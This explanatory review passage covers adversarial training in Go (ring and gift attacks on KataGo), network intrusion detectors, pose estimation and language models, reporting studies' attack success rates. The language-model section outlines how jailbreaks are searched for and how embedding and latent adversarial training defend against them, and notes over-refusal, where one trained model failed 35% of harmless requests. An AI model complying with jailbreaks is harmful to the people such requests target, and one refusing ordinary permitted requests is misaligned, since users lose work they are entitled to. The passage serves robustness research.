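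An early adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too soon. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture.

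This ring attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting this weakness rather than by being better at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

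KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary eventually won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

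Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. One figure in the table, for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

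| Program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same program | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
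| Same program | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Most of the other adversaries found variants of the ring attack that changed the ring's size or shape, or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one didn't reliably work against others.

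Adversarial training made attacks harder. The program trained for nine rounds had beaten every earlier adversary in the series, and a newly trained adversary won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. At 512 visits, however, the new adversary won 81% of games, even though its training used less than 5% of the program's computation.

A low win rate can also mean that the adversary needed more training. The May 2024 program had trained on positions from the adversary that won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, but a different adversary won 56% of games against it at the same number of visits. Like accuracy under attack, these figures give only an upper bound on robustness. The best possible opponent would win at least as often, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute how much more often.

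The computation needed to find attacks may explain much of the difference from images. Adversarial training on images generates a new perturbation for each image at every training step. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so the defender trained against only a handful of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attacks would let a program train against many more strategies. They also suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that mostly plays copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

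*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut a learned attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then exploited a different weakness in most of its successful attacks.

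### Intrusion detection: a fixed set of attacks

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested fifteen detectors that label network traffic records as normal or hostile. The attacks altered hostile records so that a detector would label them normal. Alatawi ran eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, on one neural network, then tested the altered records on the other detectors.

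Adversarial training cut the attacks' average success rate from 56% to 25%, but results varied widely by attack. PGD's success rate fell to 5% and FGSM's to 3%, while ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time and the ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner 39%. Against a combination of ordinary detectors, that version of Carlini-Wagner succeeded only 9% of the time, but PGD succeeded 98% of the time. Combining adversarial training with an ensemble lowered the average to 3%, and only ZOO still succeeded, at 27%.

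These detectors were trained and tested on the same eight attacks, all computed on the same network. The training records also carried a separate label, "adversarial", so a detector could do well by recognising the marks an attack leaves. Another classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a record, so those marks are easy to recognise. The low success rates therefore show resistance only to these particular records. Nobody in the study attacked the trained detectors directly. Direct iterative attacks broke the image networks that had been trained on perturbations from other networks.

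Alatawi concludes that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the type of attack and on the examples used in training. The results clearly support the first claim, but the study never varied the attacks used in training, so it can't show how much they matter. The attacks also changed numerical summaries of the traffic, and the study didn't check whether an intruder could produce real traffic that matches the changed summaries.

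### Pose estimation: searching for the hardest scene

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained networks to estimate the positions of a person's joints from a picture. A program generates each picture, with known joint positions, from 49 numbers that control things like the person's pose, the furniture and the camera. The adversary can choose any of these numbers. As in other adversarial training, the aim is to minimise the worst error within a defined set. But the scenes needn't resemble any particular original and the correct answer changes with them, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

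Each training batch contains 32 random scenes and 224 scenes from 16 separate searches. Each search draws scenes around its current best guess, measures the network's error on each and moves towards those with the largest errors. The searches need no gradients. The network trains on every scene they try, so the attack adds little computation to training. Searches that get stuck or end up close to others restart periodically.

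Nugent and Deng tested the networks using six search methods with a million tries each, then tried the worst scenes found for each network on all the others. The largest average joint error fell from 742 mm with ordinary training to 389 mm with adversarial training. The median error rose from 16 to 27 mm, so the network did worse on typical inputs, much as adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on images.

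Five of the six search methods in the test weren't used in training, and the sixth was a much stronger version of the training search, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attack the network had trained on. This is the closest match to the image results, probably because the training search takes little compute and always runs against the current network.

The training could still miss serious failures. On the related task of estimating a surface's angles, two of 15 training runs produced a network with a worst error above 40 degrees, while the median worst error across runs was 24.5 degrees. The scenes that caused these failures gave the other networks an average error of only 15.7 degrees, so different runs left networks weak on different scenes. Random sampling would eventually come close to the true worst case, but Nugent and Deng cannot tell how long that would take or whether a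 search has already found it.

### Language models: no small steps between words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers then turn the embeddings into more lists of numbers, called activations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

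Gradients are harder to use against a language model than against an image classifier, because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly, from 120 to 121, but can only replace one token with another. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient might show that moving from the first to (0.9, 0.2) makes a harmful answer more likely, but no token has that embedding. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results, and 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Adversarial training would have to repeat this search for each example as the weights change.

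Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe a way to avoid the search. Continuous adversarial training runs PGD on the embeddings instead of the tokens:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(h\mid e(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, h is a harmful answer, and ε limits how far each token's embedding can move. The weight update then makes a safe answer more likely, and h less likely, at the perturbed embeddings. A second term trains the model on ordinary questions and answers so it stays useful.

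The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, and a jailbreak can add or replace tokens instead of staying within ε of the original request. The training attack and the jailbreak therefore search different sets of inputs, so the main reason robustness carries over between image attacks doesn't apply. Fu and Wang prove that, for a simplified model doing linear regression, allowing larger embedding perturbations in training gives a better guarantee against changes to the input itself. This makes protection against jailbreaks plausible, but real language models are much more complicated.

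Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the activations at a middle layer. This also avoids the token search, but He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation. For classifiers built from language models, they ran the attack on a smaller copy with a quarter of certain neurons removed. Together with a way to update the model that takes less computation, this saved 29.6% of the computation per step but moderately reduced robustness.

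### Robustness and usefulness before and after

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training on perturbed embeddings. It also tried giving more weight to examples with a high loss. At one setting, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 would get 12% and 88% of the weight instead of 50% each.

Attack success in the table is an average over four kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests. Usefulness is the average score on four tests, three of knowledge and reasoning and one that uses harmless requests.

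| Model | Attack success before | After training | With reweighting | Usefulness before | After training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 79.9% | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 68.5% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 74.8% |

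Training helped the two vulnerable models greatly, with little loss of usefulness. The two Llama models already refused most harmful requests, and training without reweighting hardly changed their averages.

The averages also understate the remaining risk, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. After training, three of the attacks each succeeded against Mistral-7B 2.5% of the time, but the fourth, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded 32.5% of the time. At least 13 of the 40 requests therefore succeeded under some attack, even though the average success rate was 10%. For Llama-3-8B, the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 10% to 22.5% after training.

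Reweighting reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model then passed only 65% of the harmless-request test, down from 100%. A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a test of harmless requests. Zero successes on 40 requests are also compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

Studies report widely different losses in usefulness. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training protected well against attacks but left Llama 2 with a usefulness score of only 0.13.

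*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most latent training is too narrow because each search looks for one perturbation, often aimed at one fixed harmful answer. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful response. The paper's method searches for several perturbations at once and scores them higher when they change the model's later activations in different directions. If two perturbations each cause a change of length 1, the score is 1.41 when the changes are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular. The researchers report more varied harmful responses during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards, without a loss of general usefulness.

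Adaptive testing has overturned many published defences, so success rates under standard attacks show only the least that an attacker could achieve.

### Which parts of the image result carry over

Training against an attack that often succeeds usually makes that attack much less successful, in Go and network security as well as on images. Protection against new attacks is less dependable. It seems to require a search for attacks during training that is fast enough to repeat constantly and covers the changes a real attacker can make. The pose-estimation study nearly met both conditions. In Go, the legal moves are known exactly, but learning to exploit them takes too long to repeat thousands of times. For language models, PGD on embeddings is fast enough, but it searches mostly among inputs that nobody could type.

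KataGo's developers also can't reply that these attacks lie "outside the threat model", because the adversaries played only legal moves.
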